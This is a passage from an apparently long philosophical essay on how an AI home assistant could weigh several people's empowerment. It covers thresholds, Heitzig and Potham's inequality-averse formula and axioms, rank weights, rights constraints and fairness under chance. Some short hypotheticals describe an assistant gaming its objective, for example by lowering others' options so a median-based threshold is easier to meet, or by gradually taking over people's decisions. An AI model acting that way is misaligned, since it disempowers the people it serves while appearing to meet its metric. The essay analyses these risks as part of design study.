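If the designers raise the threshold from 1 bit to 1.01, the assistant switches from Plan 2 to Plan 3, and Ben and Chloe each lose half their outcomes. The philosopher Richard Arneson asks of any such threshold, "Why here and not higher or lower?" He sees a smooth range of levels, with no point at which a person suddenly has enough. Benbaji, in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* (2005), compares this objection to the view that "tall" is just shorthand for facts about a person's height and other people's heights. Critics think "badly off" is shorthand of the same kind.

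Much of the trouble comes from giving bits below the threshold absolute priority, rather than from the threshold itself. If each bit below the threshold counted ten times as much as a bit above it, Plan 2 would stay ahead when the threshold moved from 1 bit to 1.01. Plan 3 would overtake it only if the weight were above 101.

Crisp, who gives absolute priority to people below the threshold, answers some counterexamples by saying that defenders can move the threshold to fit them. Benbaji replies in *Sufficiency or Priority?* (2006) that moving the threshold creates a new problem. If the designers raise it to 10 bits so that Ana, with 3 bits, takes precedence over Ben, with 20, then someone with 9.9 bits would also take absolute precedence over any number of people with 10.

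Benbaji still believes in thresholds, and he thinks the hair's-breadth objection assumes what it needs to prove. A tiny step on one scale can bring about an all-or-nothing change. On a popular view, a being is a person once certain mental capacities are strong enough, and from then on killing it is murder. He sees no point in complaining that a small change in those capacities makes such a large moral difference. But *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* describes the same objection as a pressing problem for theories of moral status. The comparison therefore shows that thresholds are familiar elsewhere in ethics, but it doesn't answer the objection.

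His own version has at least three thresholds: one where a human being would cease to be a person, one at pain or poverty, and one at luxury. To support the threshold at pain, he imagines a pill that could either spare one person a pain, raising them from −1 to 0, or give another person a pleasure worth 10. He thinks the first person should get it, but that they would have no special priority if the pill would instead raise them from 0 to 1.

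Zero is a natural threshold for welfare because pain and pleasure differ in kind. The nearest equivalent for empowerment is the step from one possible outcome to two, when a person first has a choice. Even this step is gradual when measured in bits, since a light switch that works 56% of the time gives about 0.01 bits of empowerment.

Under Benbaji's rule, a benefit matters more the more lines lie above its recipient, but a large enough benefit to someone better off can outweigh it. The rule therefore doesn't depend on a single line, but Benbaji has to defend each line separately, and differences between people who lie between the same two lines don't matter. He argues that at least one line must exist because one person's need takes precedence over another's mere desire, and a need takes precedence only if the person would become badly off without the thing they need. This may show that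 there is a line, but Benbaji admits that we may not yet know exactly where it is, and we would have to give an assistant a specific number.

Robert Huseby has defended a version with one threshold at basic needs and another at contentment. Timmer, in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice* (2021), counts Huseby's *Sufficiency and the Threshold Question* (2020) among the views that place several thresholds on one scale. Two thresholds help because the most urgent claims can end at the lower one while weaker claims continue up to the higher one. A very small gain then doesn't take a person from having an overriding claim to having none.

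Priority can also shrink gradually as people approach the threshold, reaching zero there. Someone just below the threshold then has only a slightly stronger claim than someone just above it. This answers the objection, but Benbaji classifies the result as a version of the view that benefits matter more the worse off people are.

A third possibility is to leave the threshold vague. Timmer points out that after the tsunami of December 2004, nobody needed an exact poverty line to see that many people lacked food and shelter. For people in the doubtful zone, he suggests treating them as below the threshold, placing the burden of proof on anyone who says they are above it, or leaving the decision to officials. The first option is the easiest to program, since the top of the zone becomes the threshold. But it can hurt the person it should protect, even though it sounds the most cautious. If the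 zone runs from 3 to 4 bits, a threshold of 4 bits selects Plan 2, while a threshold of 3 bits selects Plan 3, which is better for Ana. If the zone runs from 2 to 3 bits, the vagueness is harmless because every threshold in the zone selects Plan 3.

### What could count as enough

A better answer to Arneson would identify something people gain at the threshold. *What is the point of sufficiency?* (2016) argues that no apparent value can play this role if reaching the threshold is supposed to make an outcome better in itself. Philosophers have nevertheless proposed several candidates, and an assistant's designers would have to restate any of them as a claim about options.

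Frankfurt holds that people have enough when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with no more than they have. Applied to options, this means that a person has enough when they have no serious interest in having more. For Ben this may take more than 6 bits, while someone who has never had a say in anything may be content with none. A fixed number of bits would protect the second person, but the threshold would then no longer depend on contentment, which was the reason for choosing it. If the assistant instead asked each housemate how much is enough, it would again be relying on what they want.

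Martha Nussbaum bases her threshold on ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, rather than on people's satisfaction. She holds that plenty of one capability cannot make up for too little of another. Axelsen and Nielsen (2015), in *Freedom from Duress*, similarly hold that people have enough when they are free from significant pressure against succeeding in each central area of life, meaning pressure that would hold back any normal person. Only the opportunity to succeed matters, so someone who chooses not to use it still has enough.

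Axelsen and Nielsen illustrate the importance of central areas with two imaginary societies that have the same level of welfare. In one, everyone has adequate health, education, social relations and political freedom. In the other, many people lack some of these but have excellent opportunities for counting blades of grass, which they greatly enjoy. Axelsen and Nielsen think the first society is more just. The second would rank higher on a profile of empowerment in bits if counting grass gave people enough distinct possible outcomes.

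To follow either account, an assistant would need a separate threshold for each area:

$$x_{i,a} \ge \tau_a \quad \text{for every person } i \text{ and every central area } a.$$

Here $x_{i,a}$ is person $i$'s empowerment in area $a$. But measuring each area separately can hide conflicts between them. Suppose Ana can afford a medical treatment or a training course, but not both. She can decide whether to have the treatment and whether to take the course, so she has 1 bit in each area. But the two choices together have only three possible outcomes (treatment, course or neither), or 1.58 bits. The assistant would report that she had enough empowerment in both areas, even though she has to give up one option to use the other.

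A list of fundamental capabilities is also difficult to compile, as Heitzig and Potham note. They deliberately base their measure on the structure of the world, not on what its states mean to people, so their formula gives the goals of seeing a doctor and counting grass the same weight. Davies (2023), in *What Do 'Humans' Need?*, sees difficulties in justifying a threshold by appeal to universal goods. Even with a good list, an assistant needs a way to decide what to do when it can't meet every item. *Defending Sufficientarianism* (2017) revises Axelsen and Nielsen's account by dividing the thresholds into two bundles, basic needs and fundamental interests in a social setting, so that one bundle can have some priority over the other.

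In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson sets the threshold at the capabilities people need to escape oppressive relationships and to take part in a democratic society as equal citizens. An assistant using this threshold would protect options such as voting, speaking at meetings and moving about freely.

Bits are particularly bad at measuring such options. In a town of 1,001 voters, if everyone else votes at random, a single vote decides the result about 2.5% of the time and gives its holder about 0.0005 bits. Going from four paint colors to five adds 0.32 bits, about 700 times as much. An assistant that protected only the total could trade away Ana's vote for almost anything.

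Philip Pettit understands freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that nobody has unchecked power over your choices. People pass his eyeball test, set out in *On the People's Terms* (2012), if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. If Ben holds the only key to Ana's room but never locks it, she has 2 bits of empowerment and meets a 2-bit threshold. She may still fail the eyeball test, because she has a reason to avoid displeasing him.

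To capture Pettit's idea, the assistant would have to require that Ana keep her options whatever Ben chooses to do. But as noted earlier, Ben could block the kitchen door with a chair. Pettit's test partly answers this difficulty because it excludes fears that would count as excessive timidity by local standards. Ana can reasonably be wary of the only person with a key, but not of everyone who owns a chair. An assistant can't make that distinction from a profile of empowerment measured in bits.

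The least demanding proposal is to protect one yes-or-no choice, which is worth 1 bit. In the house, this might be Ana's choice whether to refuse an arrangement, with the others respecting her refusal. This threshold requires no long list, and it separates having some say from having none. But a threshold of 1 bit doesn't guarantee such a choice. Two light switches that each do the opposite of what she wants one time in ten give her 1.06 bits in total, although neither is reliable. A perfectly reliable choice between tea and coffee gives her 1 bit, which also meets the threshold. Designers who care about refusal should therefore protect it directly rather than rely on the number of bits.

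### Redrawing the map

A threshold in bits also needs a fixed scale. Suppose someone can walk to any part of a room. If the assistant's map divides the room into a 5×5 grid, they can reach 25 cells and have $\log_2 25 = 4.64$ bits of empowerment. If the designers redraw the map as a 10×10 grid, the same person has $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits. They are now above a 5-bit threshold, even though what they can do hasn't changed.

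Adding the same number of bits to everyone's figure doesn't affect the rankings under the sum rule or leximin, but it does affect a threshold rule. With the threshold at 3 bits, the assistant in the shared house picks Plan 3. If a finer map adds 2 bits to every figure, the assistant picks Plan 2, as it would if the designers had lowered the threshold to 1 bit.

The designers could raise the threshold by 2 bits to compensate, but a finer map may not add the same amount for everyone. Someone who can move only along a handrail on one wall goes from 5 cells to 10 and gains 1 bit. Someone who cannot leave a fixed position in bed gains nothing. The person at the handrail was above the old threshold of 2 bits, with 2.32 bits, but is below the new threshold of 4 bits, with 3.32 bits.

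Human imprecision partly solves this problem. Suppose a person can aim for any one of the 25 large cells but lands at random in one of its four quarters. Their channel capacity on the finer map is still 4.64 bits because they can't control which quarter they land in. Designers could therefore refine the map until the capacity stops rising.

This doesn't work for Heitzig and Potham's measure. If each small cell counts as a goal, the imprecise walker reaches any chosen goal only a quarter of the time, and with an exponent of 2 the walker's figure is about 2.6 bits. Redrawing the map therefore raises a precise walker's figure by 2 bits and lowers an imprecise walker's by about 2.

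Even a stable map counts an empty corner the same as the space in front of the door. The designers could instead count four useful places: the bed, the kitchen, the bathroom and the front door. Someone who can reach all four has 2 bits on any map. Someone who can reach 16 cells and every useful place except the bathroom has 4 bits by the map but only 1.58 by the list. The list gives the more sensible answer, but it makes the threshold depend on the designers' judgment about which places matter as well as on structure.

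### Thresholds relative to others or to a baseline

Timmer distinguishes absolute thresholds, such as the calories a person needs to survive, from relative ones, which depend on how much other people have. A relative threshold for empowerment could be half the median number of outcomes, which is 1 bit below the median. If a new map adds the same number of bits to everyone, each person's shortfall stays the same. With this threshold, the rule selects Plan 3 in the shared house. Ana falls short by 3 bits under Plan 1 and by 2 bits under Plan 2, and nobody falls short under the other two plans.

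A threshold tied to the median rewards leveling down. If Ana has 1 bit and Ben and Chloe have 4 each, Ana is 2 bits short. If Ben and Chloe drop to 2 bits each, nobody is short, so an assistant could meet the threshold by taking options from them. Calculating the median before each decision removes this incentive within that decision, but an assistant that plans ahead could still lower the median now to make the next threshold easier to meet.

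A relative threshold also misses losses that everyone shares. If all three housemates have 0 bits, none of them is below the threshold. Heitzig and Potham cite research arguing that automated decision-making can gradually disempower people. If an assistant slowly took over everyone's decisions, a relative threshold would fall along with the housemates' empowerment and would not flag the loss.

The designers could instead compare each person's empowerment with what it would have been without the assistant. This cancels some errors in the map's description. If the map begins to record Ana's reading lamp, her actual and baseline figures both rise by 2 bits. But this baseline guarantees little to a person who would have had little without the assistant. It protects people from being made worse off by the assistant but doesn't ensure that they have enough, so it works better as a second safeguard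 than as the threshold itself.

### New technology and old thresholds

Suppose the threshold is 3 bits and new technology adds 3 bits to everyone's empowerment. All three housemates now meet the threshold under every plan, so the assistant picks Plan 1, with the profile (3, 9, 7). Ana has 8 outcomes and Ben has 512. Someone who accepts the threshold has no reason to object if 8 outcomes were enough before.

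The threshold is hard to set because the means people need can change while the need itself stays the same. Adam Smith observed that a linen shirt is not strictly a necessity of life, but that in his day a laborer would have been ashamed to appear in public without one. The need to appear in public without shame had not changed, but meeting it had become more expensive. Similarly, Ana may need a smartphone once her doctor accepts appointments only through an app.

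Ana's figure reflects part of this change without any adjustment to the threshold. If the doctor stops answering the telephone, Ana can bring about fewer outcomes than before. But the figure may not reflect a change in her standing. Axelsen and Nielsen imagine a society that gives one group a second vote and leaves everyone else with one. The others keep their vote, but they have less influence and an official message that they are lesser citizens, so they fall below the threshold. On this view, a gain for some people can raise the requirements for everyone else. Not every gain does so, since Ana's position is no worse if Ben acquires a thousand new films.

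A threshold should therefore rise when new options become necessary for something it protects, not whenever average empowerment rises. Someone has to review the threshold, and the housemates have conflicting interests. Ben does best under Plan 1, so he benefits from a threshold of 5 bits or more, which he can present as generosity. Chloe has 4 bits under both Plan 1 and Plan 2 but only 3 under Plan 3. If each person votes for their own empowerment, Ben and Chloe will reject every threshold between 1 and 3.5 bits, the range that helps Ana most.

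Axelsen and Nielsen acknowledge the danger of abuse by a majority. They would keep the list of central areas open to public deliberation and critical scrutiny, and insist that it isn't just a record of what most people prefer. For a home assistant, this suggests that a public body should set a minimum that the household can add to but not remove. The body would also have to set the map and the horizon, because a developer who controls either can raise people's empowerment figures without giving them any new options.

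Whoever reviews the threshold must also be able to lower it. Suppose it has risen to 8 bits after years of new technology, and a fire then destroys much of what the housemates own. If every available plan now leaves all three below 8 bits, the shortfall rule ranks the plans by total empowerment, and Ana loses her protection when she may need it most.

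## Rules between the sum and the minimum

A graded rule needs no threshold. It counts everyone's bits, but counts a bit for less the more its holder already has. Heitzig and Potham propose such a rule for AI systems that look after several people. If $I_h$ is person $h$'s empowerment in bits, a plan scores

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}, \qquad \xi > 0.$$

Each person adds a penalty of $2^{-\xi I_h}$, which is 1 for someone with no choice and shrinks toward zero as their options increase. The logarithm turns the total penalty back into bits, and the minus sign makes a smaller penalty a higher score. The inequality-aversion parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly the rule favors people with less. If Ben has one bit more than Ana, a small gain for him counts $2^{-\xi}$ times as much as the same gain for her, which is half as much at $\xi = 1$ and an eighth as much at $\xi = 3$.

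The table gives $P$ for the shared house. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Plan | $\xi = 0.1$ | $\xi = 1$ | $\xi = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0, 6, 4) | **−1.27** | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| 2 (1, 4, 4) | −1.29 | 0.68 | 1.96 |
| 3 (2, 3, 3) | −1.32 | **1.00** | **3.42** |
| 4 (2, 2, 2) | −1.38 | 0.42 | 2.42 |

The first column ranks the plans as the sum rule does, and the last ranks them as leximin does. When $\xi$ is close to zero, the penalty falls almost in a straight line as bits rise, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the total. When $\xi$ is large, the least empowered person's penalty far outweighs all the others. Plan 1 ranks first until $\xi$ reaches about 0.22, Plan 2 ranks first from there to 0.5, and Plan 3 ranks first at every higher value. Plan 4 overtakes Plan 2 at about 1.45.

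At $\xi = 1$, a person's penalty is 1 divided by the number of outcomes they can bring about, so the rule ranks plans by the harmonic mean of those numbers, which is 2.8, 4.8, 6 and 4 for the four plans. The sum rule ranks plans by the geometric mean. The $\xi = 1$ rule also gives the same ranking as Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of being each housemate, if that chooser values $b$ bits at $1 - 2^{-b}$. Anyone who accepts that value function and those odds can derive the rule without further axioms.

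### The axioms behind the formula

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, first chose this form as a natural one among several that would have met their requirements. Their 2026 paper derives it. Besides anonymity, continuity, strong Pareto and independence (the separability condition that leximin also satisfies), it uses these axioms:

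- Disempowerment focus: adding a person of unlimited power leaves $P$ unchanged.
- Delay invariance: if every goal becomes less attainable by the same factor for everyone, plans keep their ranking.
- Either Pigou–Dalton or limited trade-off. Limited trade-off requires that, for two equally powerful people, some loss to one is too large for any gain to the other to make up.
- Additivity for one person: if a lone person's life has two unrelated parts, $P$ for the whole is the sum of $P$ for the parts.

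The proof starts from a theorem of the economist Gerard Debreu. Given independence and continuity, the ranking must come from adding up $f(I_h)$ over all the people, for some increasing function $f$. Since a person of unlimited power adds nothing, $f$ must approach zero as power grows. Because $f$ is increasing, it must then be negative everywhere, so each person's term in the sum is a penalty.

Delay invariance then restricts the shape of $f$. Individual power is a logarithm, so scaling down all of a person's capabilities by the same factor subtracts a fixed number of bits. The ranking must therefore stay the same when everyone loses the same number of bits. Only three kinds of function allow this: a straight line, an exponential that grows without limit, and $-2^{-\xi x}$, which rises toward a ceiling. Pigou–Dalton excludes the first two because neither favors the less powerful person in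 an even transfer, and limited trade-off also excludes them because they have no ceiling. Additivity for one person fixes the outer logarithm, which doesn't affect how plans rank at a single moment.

Pigou–Dalton and limited trade-off are unnecessary here. The disempowerment focus already excludes a straight line and a growing exponential, because neither approaches zero. The rule's preference for the less empowered therefore follows from two axioms, one about adding an imaginary, infinitely powerful person and one about delay, so objections to the preference are really objections to those axioms.

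Delay invariance also has a technical flaw. Heitzig and Potham require that at least one possible goal already holds in every state, and a goal that already holds has a capability of exactly 1. No state can then have all of its capabilities discounted, so the axiom's case never arises and, strictly speaking, the axiom constrains nothing. The proof avoids this problem by letting individual power take any real value, although they say in the same paper that it is never negative. They could probably repair the flaw by directly requiring that a ranking stay the same when everyone loses the same number of bits, as long as nobody falls below zero. But that requirement would need its own justification, because delay would no longer explain it.

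### A fourth housemate

Under the disempowerment focus, $P$ falls whenever the group grows, because every real person has limited power and so adds a penalty. At $\xi = 1$, Plan 3 scores 1. A fourth housemate with 10 bits, or about a thousand outcomes, lowers the score to 0.997, and a newborn with half a bit lowers it to −0.27. The rule therefore creates an incentive to discourage births, as maximin does, and a much weaker incentive to discourage newcomers with plenty of options.

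Deaths have the opposite effect if the assistant drops the dead from the sum. Under Plan 2, removing Ana would raise $P$ from 0.68 to 3. If the assistant instead counts her as having 0 bits, $P$ falls to −0.17 when she dies. This fix fails under maximin, because a permanent zero makes all later plans tie. In the sum, her penalty stays at 1 under every plan, so by independence it doesn't affect how the assistant ranks plans for Ben and Chloe.

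Designers could change how the rule handles newcomers without changing how it ranks plans for a fixed group, for example by scoring each person as $2^{-2\xi} - 2^{-\xi I_h}$ and adding up the scores. A newcomer with more than 2 bits would then improve the total, and one with fewer would worsen it. This change gives up the disempowerment focus, so designers would then need Pigou–Dalton or limited trade-off to exclude the other two shapes.

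Delay invariance is open to a different objection, which is that it prevents the rule from taking account of whether people have enough. If Plans 1 and 2 each gave all three housemates 20 more bits, Ana would have about one million outcomes under the first and two million under the second, and the rule would give that difference the same weight as the one between no choice and one choice. Crisp's wine example suggests that this equal weighting is misplaced. The axiom is also incompatible with any fixed threshold, because subtracting bits from everyone can move some people below the threshold and not others.

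### Taking someone's last choice

Heitzig and Potham express the strength of the protection in a corollary. Suppose Ana and $k$ other people have 1 bit each. If

$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1,$$

then reducing Ana to 0 bits lowers $P$, whatever the others gain. The proof takes one line. Beforehand the penalties add up to $(k+1)\,2^{-\xi}$, which is at most 1, and afterwards Ana's penalty alone is 1.

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose $\xi = 1$ because it discourages the assistant from taking away a person's "last binary choice". Their argument compares Ana with one other person, and it is correct in that case but fails when there are two others. If all three housemates have 1 bit each, a choice between two outcomes, the penalties add up to 1.5. The assistant would take away Ana's only choice if that raised Ben and Chloe to 2.1 bits each, or slightly more than four outcomes, because the total would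 fall to 1.47.

| $\xi$ | Largest number of others, each starting at 1 bit, who can never override Ana |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 33 | about 8.6 billion |

The protection is stronger against gains to people who start with more. At $\xi = 1$, no gains to eight people with 4 bits each could make up for the loss of Ana's last bit, but large enough gains to nine could. The protection is weaker, as it should be, against gains to people who start with less. If Ben has nothing, taking Ana's only bit to give him more than one bit lowers the total penalty at any value of $\xi$.

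The formula gives no extra weight to people about to lose all say, although the phrase "last binary choice" suggests that it does. Only differences in bits matter, so the corollary also holds when everyone has 11 bits and Ana falls to 10, going from 2,048 outcomes to 1,024. The same number of others would be unable to override her.

The parameter $\xi$ must be about 33 to protect one person's last bit against eight billion others who start level with her. At that value, a small gain for someone one bit behind counts 8.6 billion times as much as the same gain for the person ahead, so the rule is close to leximin and has most of its problems.

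### The forty hours again

In the earlier example, the assistant has 40 hours to divide among Ana, Ben and Chloe. Ana starts with 1 bit and gains a twentieth of a bit per hour of help, while Ben and Chloe start with 3 bits each and gain one bit per hour. The assistant should spend each hour on the person for whom it reduces the total penalty most. At $\xi = 1$, it should help Ben and Chloe first, until each has about 5.3 bits, which takes under five hours in total. After that, all three should gain bits at the same rate, so Ana receives 20 of every 22 hours. At $\xi = 3$, Ana should receive roughly the first 11 hours.

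| Rule | Result | Hours for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| $\xi = 0.1$ | (1, 23, 23) | 0 |
| $\xi = 1$ | (2.6, 6.9, 6.9) | 32 |
| $\xi = 3$ | (2.9, 4.3, 4.3) | 37 |
| $\xi = 10$ | (3.0, 3.4, 3.4) | 39 |
| Maximin | (3, 3, 3) | 40 |

If people turn help into bits at rates that differ by a factor of $r$, and the assistant has enough time, the rule leaves a gap of $(\log_2 r)/\xi$ bits between them. With a factor of 20, Ana ends up 4.3 bits behind at $\xi = 1$ and 1.4 bits behind at $\xi = 3$. Raising $\xi$ narrows the gap, and leximin would close it completely. Nobody in the table loses all help because of a single missing hour, as Ana did under the headcount rule.

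Ana's veto also weakens gradually. The building work that would take the house from (1, 3, 3) to (0.99, 10, 10) is acceptable for any $\xi$ below about 3.2. If a thousand neighbors also went from 3 bits to 10, the work would be acceptable for $\xi$ up to about 7.1. For this house, values of $\xi$ between 2.2 and 3.2 would give Ana the first hours of help without letting her loss of a hundredth of a bit block everyone else's gains.

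These rules still face Fleurbaey and Tungodden's dilemma between the two tyrannies. Heitzig and Potham's rule satisfies weak Pareto, Pigou–Dalton and replication invariance, and for any finite $\xi$ it lets large enough gains to others outweigh a small enough loss to one person. It must therefore permit the tyranny of aggregation. Suppose giving Ana a second bit would take 0.01 bits from each of many people who have 10 bits. Their losses outweigh her gain if there are about 37,000 of them at $\xi = 1$, or 5.6 billion at $\xi = 3$.

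That weakness may never show in a house with three people, but it could in a product with millions of users, at least at $\xi = 1$, if one decision affected all of them. At that scale, the rule does have the advantage that its penalties add up, so choosing the best plan in each of many unconnected houses also gives the best result for all of them together. A developer would not have to decide whether the rule applies to a household or to the whole customer base, a choice they would face with Fleurbaey and Tungodden's own graded rule.

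The parameter $\xi$ controls both protection and priority. A high $\xi$ protects one person's choices from a crowd, but it also sends nearly all the help to whoever is hardest to help. Lowering $\xi$ makes the help less concentrated but weakens the protection, so a designer who wants strong protection and moderate priority cannot get both from $\xi$ alone.

### Dividing money or time

Heitzig and Potham also ask how the assistant would divide a fixed amount of a resource between two people in the same position. Let $f(m)$ be the number of bits a person gets from an amount $m$. If $f$ is linear or has diminishing returns, the assistant divides the resource equally, whereas the sum rule would be indifferent between all divisions when $f$ is linear. They suggest that $f$ might be linear for money when people pay others to make independent choices in their favor, since each payment would then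 buy one more yes-or-no decision.

They test the idea on a more detailed model. The world has $N$ yes-or-no features, and whoever controls a feature tosses a coin to decide it unless someone pays them one unit to decide it a certain way. A person's goals specify anything from one feature to all $N$. In this model $f$ has neither diminishing nor increasing returns over its whole range, but equal division is still best. It remains best if vague goals count for more than specific ones, and even if specific goals count for much more.

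The result fails when returns increase strongly. With one unit to divide between two people, $f(m) = m^2$ and $\xi = 1$, the assistant gives everything to one person. Equal division would leave each person with a quarter of a bit, and the penalties would total 1.68, compared with 1.5 when one person gets everything. Such cases are not unusual, since half the price of a car may buy no mobility. A higher $\xi$ favors equal division, which has the lower total penalty in this example at $\xi = 4$, even though the two people then have half a bit between them instead of one.

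### Minimal rights

Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and give the corollary about the last bit as an example. They defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, citing Pattanaik and Suzumura's *Individual Rights and Social Evaluation* (1996), which represents a structure of rights as a set of game forms. A game form lists what each person may choose and what follows from every combination of choices, but not what anyone wants, so it suits an assistant that does not know people's goals. If Ana has a right to decide who enters her room, the game form includes an action by which she keeps people out.

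The comparison supports protecting some choices, but not $\xi = 1$ in particular. Ana's right to refuse entry protects a specific choice, whereas her last bit of empowerment might be a choice between tea and coffee. We also would not normally say that she has a right if two housemates can cancel it by gaining about one bit each.

*How to Take Rights Seriously*, a study of fairness between generations, accounts differently for the welfare lost by protecting rights. It treats minimal rights as floors or ceilings on measurable quantities that every generation must respect. The welfare loss affects where these limits are set, but once set, they act as constraints. An assistant's designers could similarly keep $\xi$ moderate and separately forbid plans that remove certain choices, such as the choice to refuse someone entry or leave the house. The designers would then consider how many people would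 benefit from breaking a rule when they wrote the list of protected choices, not each time the assistant chose a plan.

Constraints of this kind have a drawback that Heitzig and Potham's rule avoids. Suppose a plan would give all three housemates two more bits but take away Ana's control over her door. The constraint forbids the plan, but their rule accepts it because the rule satisfies strong Pareto. The economist Amartya Sen famously showed that individual liberties can conflict in a similar way with the principle that society should follow unanimous preferences. Suzumura's *Welfarism, Individual Rights, and Procedural Fairness* reviews the many attempts since then to generalize or reject that result. Sen's result concerns preferences, so it doesn't apply exactly to a measure that ignores them. But if Ana would gladly give up control over her door for two bits, the designers face much the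 same problem, which they could solve by letting her waive the protection.

### Weights by rank

Another family of graded rules sets a person's weight by their place in the order instead of by how many bits they have. Sort the figures from lowest to highest and score a plan by

$$w_1 x_{(1)} + w_2 x_{(2)} + \dots + w_n x_{(n)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0.$$

Fleurbaey and Tungodden's rule lies between the sum and the minimum, and makes each weight a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction is one half, the weights for three people are 1, ½ and ¼, and the four plans score 3.5, 4, 4.25 and 3.5. Plan 3 scores highest for any fraction below about 0.62, Plan 2 for fractions between about 0.62 and 0.71, and Plan 1 for fractions above that range. Plan 3 also scores highest with the weights 5, 3 and 1, which correspond to the Gini index of inequality.

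These rules break the independence axiom. Suppose one plan gives Ana 1 bit and Ben 6, and another gives them 2 and 3. If Chloe has 7 bits under both plans, the first scores higher, 5.75 to 5.25. If she has 3 bits under both, the second scores higher, 4.25 to 4. The choice of plan doesn't affect Chloe's options, yet how many bits she has determines which plan scores higher. Under the first plan, lowering Chloe from 7 bits to 3 leaves Ben with the most bits, which halves his weight.

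Some people will see this as a merit, because whether Ben's six bits are a problem may well depend on whether he has more than everyone else in the house or is somewhere in the middle. But to rank two plans, an assistant would have to know the figures for everybody, including people its choice cannot affect, whereas under Heitzig and Potham's rule it needs only the figures that change.

Under rank weights, a large enough gain for one person can also outweigh any loss to another. If Ana and Ben have 1 bit each and the weights are 1 and ½, reducing Ana to 0 bits is an improvement once Ben has more than 3 bits. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule at $\xi = 1$, it would not be an improvement even if Ben had a thousand bits. However, rank weights are less sensitive to the unit of measurement. Doubling everyone's bits doesn't change a rank-weighted order, but in Heitzig and Potham's formula it has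 the same effect as doubling $\xi$.

### One robot and one human

The only published experiment with Heitzig and Potham's objective involved one human, so it does not test how the rule combines several people's empowerment. In 2025, they trained a simulated robot in a small grid world where the human wanted to reach a square behind a locked door but could not open the door. The robot did not know which square the human wanted, so every open square counted as a possible goal. They set $\xi$ to 1 and ran the training five times from different random starting points. Each time, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

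That is encouraging evidence that an assistant can learn a useful sequence of actions from empowerment alone. But with one person the formula reduces to $P = \xi I$, and every positive $\xi$ gives the same ranking of that person's situations at any given moment. The sum rule and maximin would give that ranking too. The experiment therefore could not have shown whether the robot would open a door for Ana by shutting one on Ben.

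Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, included a second person in their bystander simulations but tried only an equally weighted sum as a joint objective. Their simulations would suit comparing values of $\xi$, since they already measure both people's empowerment. A fair test would also need people who differ in how easily the assistant can help them, because the choice of $\xi$ matters most when they do.

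Larger tests require estimating empowerment outside tiny worlds. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports progress on this. It treats empowerment as the number of skills an agent can carry out from its present state. An agent trained to maximize this number learned to build a house in the video game Crafter. However, the agent was increasing its own empowerment, and its actions did not affect anyone else's options.

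Heitzig and Potham have announced a companion paper on estimating their measures at scale and testing the approach, and they call for independent attempts to find its faults. As of October 2026, neither that paper nor an independent critique of the rule for several people appears to have been published. They also leave for later work the question of how much one person can affect another's power, which matters when, for example, one person holds the key to another's room.

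## Chance, time and measurement error

Suppose the assistant can open only one of two doors this evening. Ana's door would give her four ways to spend the evening (2 bits of empowerment) and leave Ben with 0 bits. Ben's door would do the reverse. The assistant could toss a coin to choose the door, or arrange the evening so that each of them has half a bit for certain.

A rule that protects the least empowered person doesn't settle this choice until its designers say when to look for that person. Before the toss, Ana and Ben each expect 1 bit, which is more than the half bit they would get under the sure plan. After the toss, one of them always has 0 bits, which is less. If $x_i$ is the number of bits person $i$ ends up with, the assistant could maximize either of two quantities:

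$$\min_i \mathbb{E}[x_i] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_i x_i\big].$$

Maximizing the lowest expectation, on the left, leads to choosing the coin over the sure plan, and maximizing the expected minimum, on the right, reverses that choice. The two quantities are equal only if the same person is worst off whatever the outcome. The sum rule doesn't have this discrepancy, because the expected total always equals the sum of each person's expectation.

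Designers can settle the question without realizing it when they choose how to measure empowerment. Channel capacity gives Ana 1 bit if calculated before the toss, because her choice will take effect half the time, and either 2 bits or 0 if calculated afterward. Heitzig and Potham's measure penalizes unreliable goals, so it gives her 0 bits even before the toss, as in the example where Ben locked her door half the time.

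### The fairness of a coin toss

Economists call a criterion ex ante if it judges people's prospects before the uncertainty is resolved, and ex post if it judges the results. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that a ranking can satisfy both criteria when the probabilities are known. In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) says Harsanyi's 1955 theorem shows that a ranking that satisfies both must add up people's utilities, and so cannot have even the slightest aversion to inequality in them.

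The best-known argument for looking at prospects comes from Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). If only one of two people can have something, tossing a coin for it seems better than handing it to one of them, although the result is equally unequal either way. Fleurbaey compares these two options with a gamble in which both people win or both lose. In the house, the gamble could be a master switch that opens both doors half the time and otherwise opens neither.

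| Plan | Heads (Ana, Ben) | Tails (Ana, Ben) | Lowest expectation | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Ana's door | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin picks the door | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Master switch | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Half a bit each | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Fleurbaey thinks most people would prefer the coin to opening Ana's door, and the master switch to the coin. Neither rule gives both judgments, because the lowest expectation ties the coin with the master switch and the expected minimum ties the coin with opening Ana's door. He reports a proposal by Ben Porath and others to take a weighted sum of the two kinds of criterion. With equal weights, opening Ana's door scores 0, the coin 0.5, the master switch 1 and the sure plan 0.5. This gives the intuitive order but ties the coin with the sure plan. The coin ranks above the sure plan if the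 lowest expectation has more than half the weight.

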